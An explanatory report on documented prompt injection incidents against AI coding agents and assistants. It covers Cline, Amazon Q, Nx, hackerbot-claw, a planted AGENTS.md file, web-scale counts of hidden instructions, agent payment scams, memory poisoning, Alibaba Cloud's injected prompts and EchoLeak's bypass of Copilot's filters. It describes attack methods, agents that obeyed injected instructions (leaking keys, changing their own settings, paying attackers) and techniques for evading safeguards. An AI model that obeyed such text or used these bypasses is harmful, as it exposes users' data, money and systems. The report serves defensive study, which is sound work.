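Rizwan explains how an attacker could have stolen the keys but does not say that this key was stolen that way. Khan had seen strange failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, of a kind his own tool for testing cache attacks can cause. He thought the sorting job was the most obvious entry point but said it was unclear how the attacker got in.

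Michael Bargury, the Zenity researcher, found much of the missing evidence. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), he reports recovering a deleted bug report from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account whose name resembled that of GitHub's own automation service had opened the report on 28 January, 12 days before Khan published. The report's title closely followed Khan's test wording, which had been visible in a public copy of the project that Khan used for experiments. About five minutes after opening the report, the account's owner closed it and changed the title to "user error".

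The title directed Claude to a package whose installation script would download and run a second script. The owner had deleted that second script, and Bargury writes that he could not recover it, so its exact effect is unknown.

| Link in the chain | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| A bug report could make Cline's agent run a stranger's code | Khan's tests, and Rizwan's confirmation of the flaw | Proven |
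| Somebody tried this on the real project | The archived report of 28 January | Proven |
| The agent obeyed | No public log, but Claude obeyed in all of Khan's tests | Very likely |
| The attacker's code altered the cache | Unusual failures in the nightly job in the following days | Likely |
| The altered cache gave away the npm key | The timing, and the anonymous email of 10 February | Likely |
| Somebody used the exposed key to publish version 2.3.0 | Cline's investigation | Proven |

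Bargury is highly confident that the account's owner stole the keys and published the release. The public evidence doesn't connect the account to the release that directly, and someone else who had seen Khan's tests, or had bought or found the key, could have published it. Bargury also thinks the attacker was a bug hunter rather than a criminal, because the same account had just attacked a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for that purpose, and because the altered release did so little.

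The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) describes the injection with the word "reportedly", a sensible caution. The Cline case still very probably counts as a prompt injection incident, because a stranger's text appears to have made an agent run a program that exposed a key, and somebody used the key to put unwanted software on other people's computers.

### What the altered release cost

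Accounts differ on what the commonly reported figure of about 4,000 measures. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports that the release installed OpenClaw on roughly 4,000 developers' systems. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* gives roughly 4,000 downloads. npm's download counts include repeated installations and automated tests, so the number of people affected was probably lower. Microsoft's security researchers saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026).

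Cline says that the release contained no malicious code and that nobody obtained users' data. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists the release as malicious but describes OpenClaw as harmless. These accounts can be reconciled, because installing an agent on someone's computer without permission is an abuse even if the agent itself is harmless.

Most of the measured cost was repair work. Cline checked every version it had released through four distribution channels over eight weeks. It replaced its publishing keys, removed its AI sorting jobs and moved its npm releases to a system without long-lived keys. It also asked outside security firms to examine its automated jobs.

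The damage could have been far greater. Until 9 February, anyone with the exposed keys could also have published to Cline's editor extension, which had more than five million installations. An attacker could have made the same release steal passwords. Rizwan concludes that giving a model a shell in a job that reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

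### Amazon Q: destructive instructions in an official release

In the Amazon Q case of July 2025, the attacker got in with code and intended to do the damage with text.

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and is available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. On 13 July a hacker submitted a pull request to the extension's public project. An automated AWS service built the proposed code to test it, which meant running it. AWS (2025) explains in its bulletin on that service that the attacker's code could then read the project's access key from the memory of the computer running it. *CodeBreach*, by the cloud security company Wiz, confirms that the attacker used a pull request this way.

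AWS had given the key permission to change the project, though it should have allowed little. The hacker used it to add a file of instructions in English, along with code to pass them to Amazon Q's command-line agent. The instructions told the agent to return the user's computer to a nearly new state and delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS published the instructions in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. According to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025), suspicious activity was noticed on 23 July, and AWS released a clean version the next day.

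The hacker told reporters that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater", according to *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the 404 Media article that broke the story. The hacker also claimed to have had enough access to do much more harm.

People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). This total covers all versions, though it is sometimes mistaken for the number of people exposed. AWS has not published an installation count for version 1.84.0, which was current for about a week.

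AWS's public account changed within two days. The first version of its bulletin, on 23 July, said that someone had tried to change the code but that users had not been affected. The revised version, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), acknowledged that the extension had shipped with the malicious code, but said a syntax error had stopped the code from working or changing any customer's systems. AWS also told the press that "no customer resources were impacted", in a statement that mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025) reproduces.

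AWS has an interest in making this claim, but outsiders can check it better than most company statements. Anyone with a copy of version 1.84.0 can look for the error, and AWS published a digital fingerprint of the file so that people could confirm they had the right one. According to the official record of the flaw, which Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* reproduces, the inserted code ran when the user started the extension but failed to call the agent.

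The model therefore never received the text. Many reports called the case a prompt injection, and the hacker clearly intended one, but it was only an attempt and doesn't show whether Amazon Q would have followed the instructions. The error may have been deliberate, since the press report on mbgsec describes the code as a defective wiper meant to send a message. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* notes that the code was also written not to run in test environments, where AWS might have spotted it. A criminal would have reason to do this, but so would a prankster who needed the code to reach a public release.

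The known harm was a stolen access key, an emergency release and the work of removing version 1.84.0 from users' computers. There is no evidence that anyone lost a file.

### Nx: malware that gave orders to AI tools

Six weeks later, attackers did get instructions through to AI agents on other people's computers. They used conventional malware to deliver them.

Nx, a set of tools for building software, is installed about six million times a week. Its developers used an automated job to check pull request titles. In *S1ngularity*, Nx's account of the attack, Strumpflohner explains that the job put each title into a shell command without first making it safe. An attacker submitted a pull request with commands in its title, and GitHub's computer ran them. The attacker then used the resulting access to make another job send them Nx's npm key.

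The Nx and Cline attacks both began with a title that a stranger had typed on GitHub. In the Nx attack, a shell ran the title as computer code, and no language model read it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the title to the shell strictly as data, much as a parameterised query does for a database. The same change would not have protected Cline, because its agent had to read the title to sort the report.

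On 26 August 2025 the attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages, which stayed available for four hours. An installation script searched each victim's computer for passwords and keys, then uploaded what it found to a new public project in the victim's GitHub account.

The script also looked for three AI tools, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with the usual permission requests switched off and told it in English to list files that might be interesting. @IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策* (2026), citing an analysis by the software company Docker, explains that the attackers did not need to exploit another flaw to search the computer because the tools already had the user's permissions.

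The harm is better measured than in any other coding case because the attackers left the stolen data in public. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked, including over 2,000 different passwords and keys that still worked when checked. The security company GitGuardian, whose figures @IT cites, counted 2,349 secrets in 1,079 projects. The counts differ partly because GitHub was removing the projects while researchers were collecting them.

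In a second, arguably worse wave, the attackers used stolen GitHub keys to make more than 6,700 private projects public. These came from at least 480 accounts, about two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. A third wave exposed more than 500 projects from a single organisation.

More than a day after GitHub removed the first leaked data, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub keys still worked. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub cancelled keys in bulk. Wiz contacted over 50 large organisations whose data had leaked, and the vast majority had not known they were affected.

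The AI tools contributed little to all this. Wiz examined more than a thousand cases and found that the attackers' plan failed at several points:

- About half the victims had none of the three AI tools installed.
- Claude refused in almost a quarter of its interactions. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often.
- Default limits on which folders Gemini could read stopped almost a quarter of its searches.
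- Many of the searches that did run covered only Nx's own folder and produced 14 or 15 harmless files.

The AI search stole data in under a quarter of cases. It yielded about 20,000 files, but Wiz found fewer than 100 different working secrets in them. The ordinary script had collected thousands. Without the AI tools, the attack would still have caused nearly all of the measured harm.

The attackers rewrote their instructions at least twice during the four hours. In one version, they described the search as an authorised security test, presumably to make it sound legitimate. Wiz found that this wording made the models refuse more often.

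The Nx attack included injected instructions that some agents obeyed, and a few secrets leaked as a result. But the attacker was already running programs on the victims' computers. Counting all 1,700 victims under prompt injection would attribute harm to the injected text that a conventional script had caused.

### An agent that recognised the attack

Agents have also refused injected instructions in real attacks. One refusal is unusually well documented because the agent published its objections on GitHub.

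In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven open-source projects, including projects from Microsoft and the monitoring company DataDog. Its profile described it as an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), written by a co-founder of the security company StepSecurity, reconstructs the attacks from the projects' public logs.

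One target, ambient-code, used Claude to review pull requests. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md when it starts and treats it as guidance from the project's owners. The attacker submitted a pull request that replaced the file's contents with friendly, casually worded instructions for Claude to add a message to the project's front page, save the change and post a comment approving the pull request.

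The review job was badly configured. It loaded the attacker's version of the file, told Claude to read it as the project's main instructions, and allowed any GitHub user to start a review. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still refused and opened its review with a warning about the injection.

The attacker tried again with instructions disguised as ordinary review guidelines. Claude compared them with the changes in the pull request, found that the attacker had just added them, and advised the maintainers not to merge. The second review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

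Even if Claude had obeyed, it could not have altered the front page, because the job's permissions allowed it to read pull requests and post comments but not change files. It could still have posted the false approval, and its refusal prevented that.

Two refusals are weak evidence of how often Claude refuses in general. Claude Opus 4.5 had obeyed every time in Khan's tests of the Cline flaw, though both the model and the request were different. Khan used the title to request one technical step that seemed to help with the assigned job. The instructions in the ambient-code file were much more suspicious, because they told a reviewer to deface a project and approve the attacker's work.

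The account did far more damage with conventional attacks, which didn't require manipulating a model. Sharma writes in one place that the account ran code in at least four of the seven projects and in another that it did so in at least six, while InfoQ (2026) reports five. These attacks exploited automated jobs that ran a stranger's code or that treated the name of a file or branch as a shell command, as happened with the title in the Nx case.

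The worst affected was Trivy, a widely used security scanner made by Aqua Security. The attacker stole an access key through an automated job and used it 19 minutes later to change the project. The key was also used to make the project private, delete years of releases, from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1, and upload a suspicious file to a marketplace for editor extensions. Aqua Security removed the file and the faulty job, restored the project and had to republish its software. Sharma does not say how many users were affected.

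In the same campaign, the attacker's text failed against a carelessly set up agent, but the attacker's code succeeded against several projects whose jobs had older, well-known flaws.

### A planted file in October 2026

A more recent case involved a programmer's computer rather than a public project. In October 2026, Forever Security, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, reported that it had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from a text file in the customer's Downloads folder, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026).

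The file was called AGENTS.md. Developers use files with this name, like those named CLAUDE.md, to give instructions to coding agents, and this one was aimed at OpenAI's agent, Codex. Nobody knew how it had got there. A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click or permission. Operating systems prompt the user before running a downloaded program, but there is no need for a prompt when the file is plain text.

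Codex follows such a file only in folders it trusts, but it trusts the Downloads folder once the user has worked there. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that half of Forever Security's customers run an agent in that folder at least sometimes.

Forever Security's account indicates that the injected text worked on the model, because the agent tried to install the package that would have caused the harm. The monitoring software then blocked the installation. No harm to the customer is on record, so this was a foiled attack rather than an incident with losses. The evidence comes from the company whose product stopped the attack, and the origin of the file remains unexplained.

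The company's researchers repeated the attack on an isolated computer, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malicious package. Codex ran it in more than 90% of attempts. Codex also changed its own settings so that every later session, in any project, would run the attacker's command.

Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers had to write a different attack. Their file contained a request to save a small settings change that looked like part of a company's network setup. The change would send Claude Code's requests, including the user's login key, to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code saved the change in about half of the tests, and the captured key let the researchers take over the account. The two percentages are not a fair comparison of the agents, because the researchers gave them different tasks.

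The wording of the planted file supports the explanation for Claude's refusals at ambient-code. The file was long, about 13 KB, and read like dull engineering guidelines, whereas the researchers found that the agent refused a short request to install the package. Clubic adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have no ordinary bug to fix, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md file in its folder is working as intended.

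Attackers are also putting instructions into the tools that agents use. Ox Security, another vendor, analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* (2026) reports that 22% of the suspicious connectors built on the Model Context Protocol contained prompt injection or misleading tool descriptions, while 16% ran code when installed or loaded. Among suspicious "skills", which are packaged instructions that teach an agent a task, 26% contained such text and 0% ran code when installed or loaded.

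These are shares of the components that Ox Security had already flagged, so they don't show what proportion of all connectors or skills is dangerous. They also don't show that any agent followed injected instructions. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* likewise describes flaws that Novee Security researchers demonstrated in tools from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but doesn't identify a victim.

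## Hidden instructions found on websites and in documents

Researchers can search public web pages for instructions aimed at AI agents and count them, which they can't do with private emails or company files. But these counts only cover attempts. To show that an instruction worked, somebody has to find an agent in real use that obeyed it. They then have to find out what the agent's action cost to show a loss.

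### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

The most detailed count comes from a study that Khodayari and colleagues published in April 2026. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. A host is the part of an address that names the site, such as shop.example.com, and can have thousands of pages.

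Checking every page with a language model would have taken too much computing power, so they searched for known phrases. They collected wording from earlier research, company reports and published attacks, then added variants by swapping in synonyms, for example "commands" for "instructions". This gave them 3,963 phrases, which matched 27,860 passages. Some of these came from tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers worked through the matches and kept those that gave orders to a machine. They judged near-identical matches together. In the end they confirmed 12,075 instructions, or 43% of the matches, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts:

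- 9,676 pages ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ 8 pages per million
- 285 hosts ÷ 24.8 million ≈ 11 hosts per million

About eight in a million of these pages contain such an instruction, but agents don't read pages at random. Their users send them to shops, job boards and technical documentation, and an attacker can push a page up the search rankings. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains and much higher rates among those ranked below 100,000th, but job listings and shopping sites had elevated rates even among popular domains.

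Of the pages that contained an instruction in October 2025 and that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained one then. This can't be turned into a growth rate, because the sample leaves out pages whose owners had removed an instruction before October 2025.

### Why site owners wrote most of them

The people who run the websites wrote four-fifths of these instructions. Few came from criminals who slipped a command into somebody else's site.

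| Who added the text | Instructions | Share | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site operators | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 |
| People who posted listings, such as job adverts | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 |
| People who commented or posted in forums | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 |

Operators account for 80.6% of the instructions partly because they can add one to every page at once. Before a server sends a page, it sends HTTP headers, which are lines of information that browsers use but do not display. An operator can add a line for AI systems to the server's settings once, and the server will then send it with every page. Headers carried 5,408 of the operators' 9,731 instructions. Commenters cannot change the headers and have to post each instruction separately. Operators therefore average 54 instructions per host, while commenters average fewer than three. When hosts are counted instead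 of instructions, the operators' share falls to 63%.

Website owners also have a motive to hide instructions, because many object to AI companies copying their sites with programs called crawlers. Owners can ask crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt, but Khodayari and colleagues note that AI agents do not consistently follow it. Owners whose requests are ignored may try putting instructions for the visiting model in their pages instead.

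Whether such an owner is an attacker is a matter of judgement. Owners have some right to decide how others use their writing, but that doesn't entitle them to make a stranger's assistant print nonsense. If Maria asks her assistant to summarise a caterer's site and gets a page of random numbers, she has lost her summary because of a dispute between the caterer and AI companies.

### What the instructions ask for

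To study what the instructions were meant to do, Khodayari and colleagues added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet servers directly instead of following links. This raised the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts. They searched both services specifically for pages with the attack phrases, so the larger total is useful for describing the instructions but not for estimating how common they are.

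| Aim | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers or repeat a word |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page |
| Expose AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a given phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the task and do something else |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Write only a positive review |
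| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal secret keys |

One instruction can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total. The researchers class disruption as offensive, but it overlaps heavily with protection. The most common template, with 3,504 instructions, is an order to return random numbers. One version also states that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property, so its author was clearly trying to keep crawlers out.

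Instructions that could do serious damage are rare. Thirteen, fewer than 0.1% of the total, are attempts to steal data. Another 157, found on 24 hosts, contain commands of the kind that delete files or database tables.

The number of hosts also overstates how many people had the idea independently. A single template, an instruction to return a fixed phrase forever, appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts. The count for one type of header is almost identical, which suggests that about half the hosts share software or copied the same settings. Overall, 54 templates cover 95% of the instructions.

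About 87% of the instructions were invisible to a human visitor, mostly because they were in headers, comments or other parts of a page that browsers never display. The intent to hide an instruction is clearer when someone put it in the page's displayed text and then concealed it, for example with white letters on a white background. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,703 instructions concealed in the displayed text and 236 that a visitor could see.

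### How often models obeyed them

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the instructions the researchers had found. They drew 100 different instructions at random and asked 13 models, ranging from small ones that run on a laptop to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read each answer to see whether the model had followed the instruction.

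The models obeyed in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The format made a large difference:

| Format | What the model received | Obeyed | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words alone | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | An outline of the page as a browser shows it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The source code and the headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models did worst, following the hidden instructions 8.0% of the time on plain text, against 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Khodayari and colleagues think source code helps models resist because it shows when an instruction is inside a comment or in zero-height text. Converting the page to plain text removes these clues, so the instruction looks like any other sentence.

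Failures caused by long source code explain only a small part of the difference. Source code overflowed some models' context windows, and a model that gives no answer cannot follow an injected instruction, but leaving those failures out raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%. Snapshots, which rarely caused failures, also had a rate of 1.1%. The difference may even be understated, because plain text normally leaves out headers and comments. Some of the 100 instructions may never have reached the model in that format, which would make 3.9% too low for the ones that did.

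The two commercial models of undisclosed size pointed out the attack in 25.1% of trials, and the small models did so in 4.8%. In six trials, a model identified the injected instruction and followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

With eight affected pages per million and 1.6% compliance, an agent that read random pages would obey one of these instructions about once every eight million pages, usually producing a spoilt summary. This estimate is crude, partly because the test gave rare and common instructions equal weight. It is also a poor guide to what would happen with agents that have tools, since the models in the test could only write text, or with skilled attackers who adapt their wording to a particular model, as they do in laboratory tests.

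### What a keyword search misses

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found by keyword search try to replace the model's task outright. But many of their search phrases were orders to ignore earlier instructions, so the search was bound to find mostly orders of that kind. It would miss a polite request worded like routine guidance, because the request would contain none of the phrases. The file that nearly made a customer's coding agent install a malicious package in October 2026 read like dull engineering guidelines, and a search like this would probably have missed it.

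The search could also miss instructions in other languages, in code or in images. Common Crawl contains little from behind login pages, including most social media. A site can show Common Crawl a clean page and show the instruction only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound. A serious attacker has more reason than a prankster to disguise the wording, so the search probably undercounts dangerous instructions more than pranks.

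### Google's scan and the collections by security companies

Google also searched Common Crawl and published its findings in April 2026. It used software to find common attack phrases and its Gemini model to assess whether each passage was out of place on the page, then had people check the results. Most of the instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business, notes to guide AI summaries, or efforts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that sends endless text, so that reading it would waste time and money.

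Google found only a few instructions aimed at stealing data, and some that told agents to delete the user's files. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of cases in the malicious category grew by 32%. Google takes this as a sign that attackers are becoming more interested. It gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl's monthly editions also vary between two and three billion pages, so a larger edition in February could explain much of the rise unless Google adjusted for it.

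Security companies have published smaller collections with more alarming examples. *Fooling AI Agents*, published on 3 March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes 13 cases. The most elaborate was an advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and customer comments. Its page contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad-review system to approve the advertisement. The scammers hid the text in different ways, encoded it and repeated it in several languages.

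Unit 42 believes this was the first reported injection of its kind. It is better evidence of criminal intent than most of what Google found, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed ad checker.

Unit 42's statistics need the same care. In its data, 28.6% of the instructions were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past content moderation, but it doesn't publish the totals. It also rates severity by what an instruction would do if an agent obeyed, so a hidden comment with an instruction to delete the agent's database counts as critical, even though Google considers such simple commands unlikely to work.

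Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten instructions that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. They were meant to make agents hand over a secret key, delete what looks like a backup folder or send $5,000 through PayPal, among other things. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered the report together with Google's, since both came out in the same week.

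Sewani writes that every case ends with "a real-world action", but he documents no agent that took one. Some of his cases also look less threatening than he suggests. One blogger hid a paragraph in a footer asking AI systems to credit the author and mention cows repeatedly. Whoever wrote the request for a secret key also told the model, on the same page, not to reveal "the flag", which is what players hunt for in hacking competitions. That person may have wanted to stop people from solving a puzzle with AI.

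The collections overlap, so their counts can't be added together. The request for $5,000 appears in both Unit 42's list and Sewani's, and a site that tries to make agents buy running shoes appears in both Unit 42's list and a later Zscaler report.

### Requests for small payments

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which the press covered in early July 2026, links the running-shoe site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each of which points to a similar site. Zscaler, also a security company, closely examined one of these sites, which poses as the documentation for a Python package. The attacker filled the page with search terms, so a coding agent looking for help with the package is likely to find it.

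The attacker uses text outside the page's visible area to tell the agent that buying a $3 developer licence will make an error go away. The page offers a card payment link and a crypto wallet address, with instructions to send 0.0012 ether. After the payment, the page displays a fake licence key. Human visitors also see a demand for payment, so the same site can cheat people and agents.

Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attacker may have chosen a small sum to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. A cap of $1,000 a day would have prevented most of the loss from Grok's wallet in May 2026, but it would not stop a $3 payment. An attacker would need 50,000 such payments, however, to equal the lowest estimate of the Grok theft. A list of approved recipients would stop both attacks.

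Zscaler then built an agent that could browse and make payments, set no spending limit, and sent it to the site with each of 26 models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test ran in an isolated environment with no real money. Zscaler does not report how often each model paid in repeated attempts, so the results show how many models failed on one page but do not give a compliance rate.

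In a related campaign, a site impersonating DeBank, a crypto portfolio tracker, used hidden text to instruct models to treat it as the official site. Zscaler asked the same 26 models which sites were trustworthy. None accepted the fake when also given the real DeBank page. Without the real page, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared with other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone.

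The wallet on the licence site had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the site asked for. Zscaler suggests that the attacker used the same wallet in earlier attacks. The payments could have come from human victims of another fraud, and nothing connects them to an agent.

Zscaler found real attempts to trick agents into paying and showed that some models would pay in a test, but it did not find an agent that had paid in real use. Neither did Khodayari and colleagues, Google, Unit 42 or Sewani. Some of the coverage missed this. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses. Paganini's headline, *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (2026), makes a similar claim.

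### Text written to sway a decision

Some people plant instructions to influence a decision about themselves. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 that promote a job candidate. One is an instruction to give the candidate full marks in every category and take five points off everybody else. Some employers also plant instructions in job adverts, asking any AI assistant to begin the application with a specific phrase, which exposes applicants who let software apply for them.

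*Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026), an article for solicitors, describes two cases of prompt injection in the courts. In one, lawyers in Brazil added a sentence in capitals to a petition, telling AI to contest it only superficially and not to challenge the documents, regardless of any other instructions. The court's system detected the sentence and blocked it. Smith treats the court's software as the target, but the wording may fit the other side's software better, since the opponent normally contests a petition.

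In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a case in Connecticut, a claimant without a lawyer used white text to hide instructions in his filings for any AI reviewer to agree with him and treat an earlier ruling as a mistake to be corrected in his favour. The court said that it did not use AI to review filings. Somebody noticed the text, and the claimant lost the right to file electronically.

Neither attempt is known to have changed a decision, and the only recorded penalty was against the person who made one of them. Smith expects the greater danger to come from lawyers who use AI to summarise the other side's documents. He thinks the risk is easy to exaggerate for ordinary business records, because most were written before any dispute, when the writers had no reason to include instructions for a lawyer's software. The risk is higher for witness statements and letters written during a case.

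Scientists have also reportedly hidden instructions in papers to get favourable peer reviews, the assessments other scientists make before publication. Unit 42 links to a Guardian article from July 2025 about this and lists review manipulation among the low-impact cases that came before its own. The hidden instructions can work only if a reviewer gives the paper to a language model. Unit 42 mentions no paper that a journal accepted because of them.

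Success would be hard to detect in any of these settings. A favorable review that a model wrote because of a hidden sentence looks like any other favorable review. Most known cases are ones where somebody spotted the hidden text, so they can't show how often the trick works.

### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Companies have also tried to influence which products AI assistants recommend. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers named the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Microsoft's *Manipulating AI memory for profit* explains how it works:

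1. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website.
2. The button is a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, because the web address contains the text of the prompt.
3. Hidden in the link is an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first.
4. If the assistant saves this to its long-term memory, the instruction can affect later conversations about other subjects.

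When the visitor clicks, they send a prompt that the company wrote. This is similar to the website that secretly adds text to whatever a visitor copies.

According to Aviatrix, a cloud security company, Microsoft found over 50 prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries within 60 days. These were ordinary businesses, and free tools made such buttons easy to add. Aviatrix compares the practice to search engine optimisation, which aims to raise a website's search ranking, and warns that the prompts could bias advice on health and finance.

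Microsoft says only that the links "attempt" to plant instructions, while The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the assistants' recommendations as permanently skewed. Microsoft's count of prompts does not show how many visitors clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many people later received worse advice. If Maria's assistant recommended an expensive caterer because of a planted instruction, she would probably never find out, so losses of this kind may go unrecorded.

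### Instructions from a customer's own supplier

In most of these cases a stranger wrote the text, but in December 2026 Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company that rents out computing power, admitted that it had sent instructions to its own customers' AI agents. Customers can manage their Alibaba servers by typing commands into the company's official tool, and some let an agent do this.

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer, who posts as ZengLeiPro, had used the tool normally for about an hour when some of his requests began to fail. Instead of the usual answer, some came back with a long block of English text. It presented itself as part of a security check and asked the agent for:

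- the user's login name, email address and internet address
- the agent's name and model
- the location of the project's code
- the agent's task, its instructions and the tools it could use

The developer's requests needed none of this information. He repeated them with a separate program that checked the server's identity, which confirmed that the answers came from Alibaba Cloud. The answers contained the instructions only when a request carried the exact label that the official tool uses. Small changes to the label produced ordinary errors instead. He ran all his checks from one computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

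The company then confirmed that it had sent the text. In a statement on the social network Weibo on 2 December, it said that the developer's agent had made requests at a high rate, which triggered a measure against automated abuse. The company said it wanted to separate suspicious traffic from normal use and would have used the details only for security. It promised to stop returning such measures as prompts. The high request rate does not fully explain the incident, because the developer could also get the text with a single request, although his earlier hour of heavy use may have marked his account.

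Alibaba Cloud's purpose was similar to that of site owners who try to expose AI visitors. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 such instructions on 18 hosts, telling an agent to contact an outside address or otherwise reveal itself. Alibaba Cloud asked for far more, and it asked paying customers through a tool they had reason to trust. An agent that ignored unknown websites but accepted answers from its owner's cloud provider would still have read the request.

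There is no evidence that any agent obeyed. ZengLeiPro supplied none of the details, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether other customers supplied any. The company should have a record of every reply on its servers, so it could answer that question.

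## Flaws that researchers demonstrated in products in use

Security researchers can test whether an injected instruction works in a real product by attacking their own accounts. If the attack succeeds, they usually tell the maker privately and wait for a fix before publishing. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives criminals less chance to copy the attack. The tests provide detailed evidence about products with real users, although the only data stolen is normally the researcher's own.

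The process usually has four steps:

1. The finder builds a working attack and sends the maker a description.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and repairs it. If the product runs on the maker's servers, customers don't have to install anything.
3. The maker may register the flaw in the CVE catalogue, with a severity score from 0 to 10.
4. The finder publishes an account of the attack, often on the same day as the maker's notice.

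Registration and publication are both optional, so a flaw can disappear without outsiders learning that it existed.

### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It searches the emails, files and chats that the employee can open and adds the closest matches to the context window. Outsiders cannot use a company's Copilot, but they can send an employee an email that it could find in a search.

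In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems, used an email to get internal data out of Copilot through a flaw they named EchoLeak. The email made Copilot write the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information to the researchers' server.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the attack got past four of Microsoft's safeguards:

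- **The injection filter.** The researchers worded the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the filter let it through.
- **The link filter.** Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but missed links in a less common format.
- **The list of approved sites.** The browser would load images only from certain sites. One of them was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request, so it passed the data on.
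- **The source references.** Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, but the email told it not to mention this one.

The researchers also filled the email with headings on common office subjects, such as leave and staff induction, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions.

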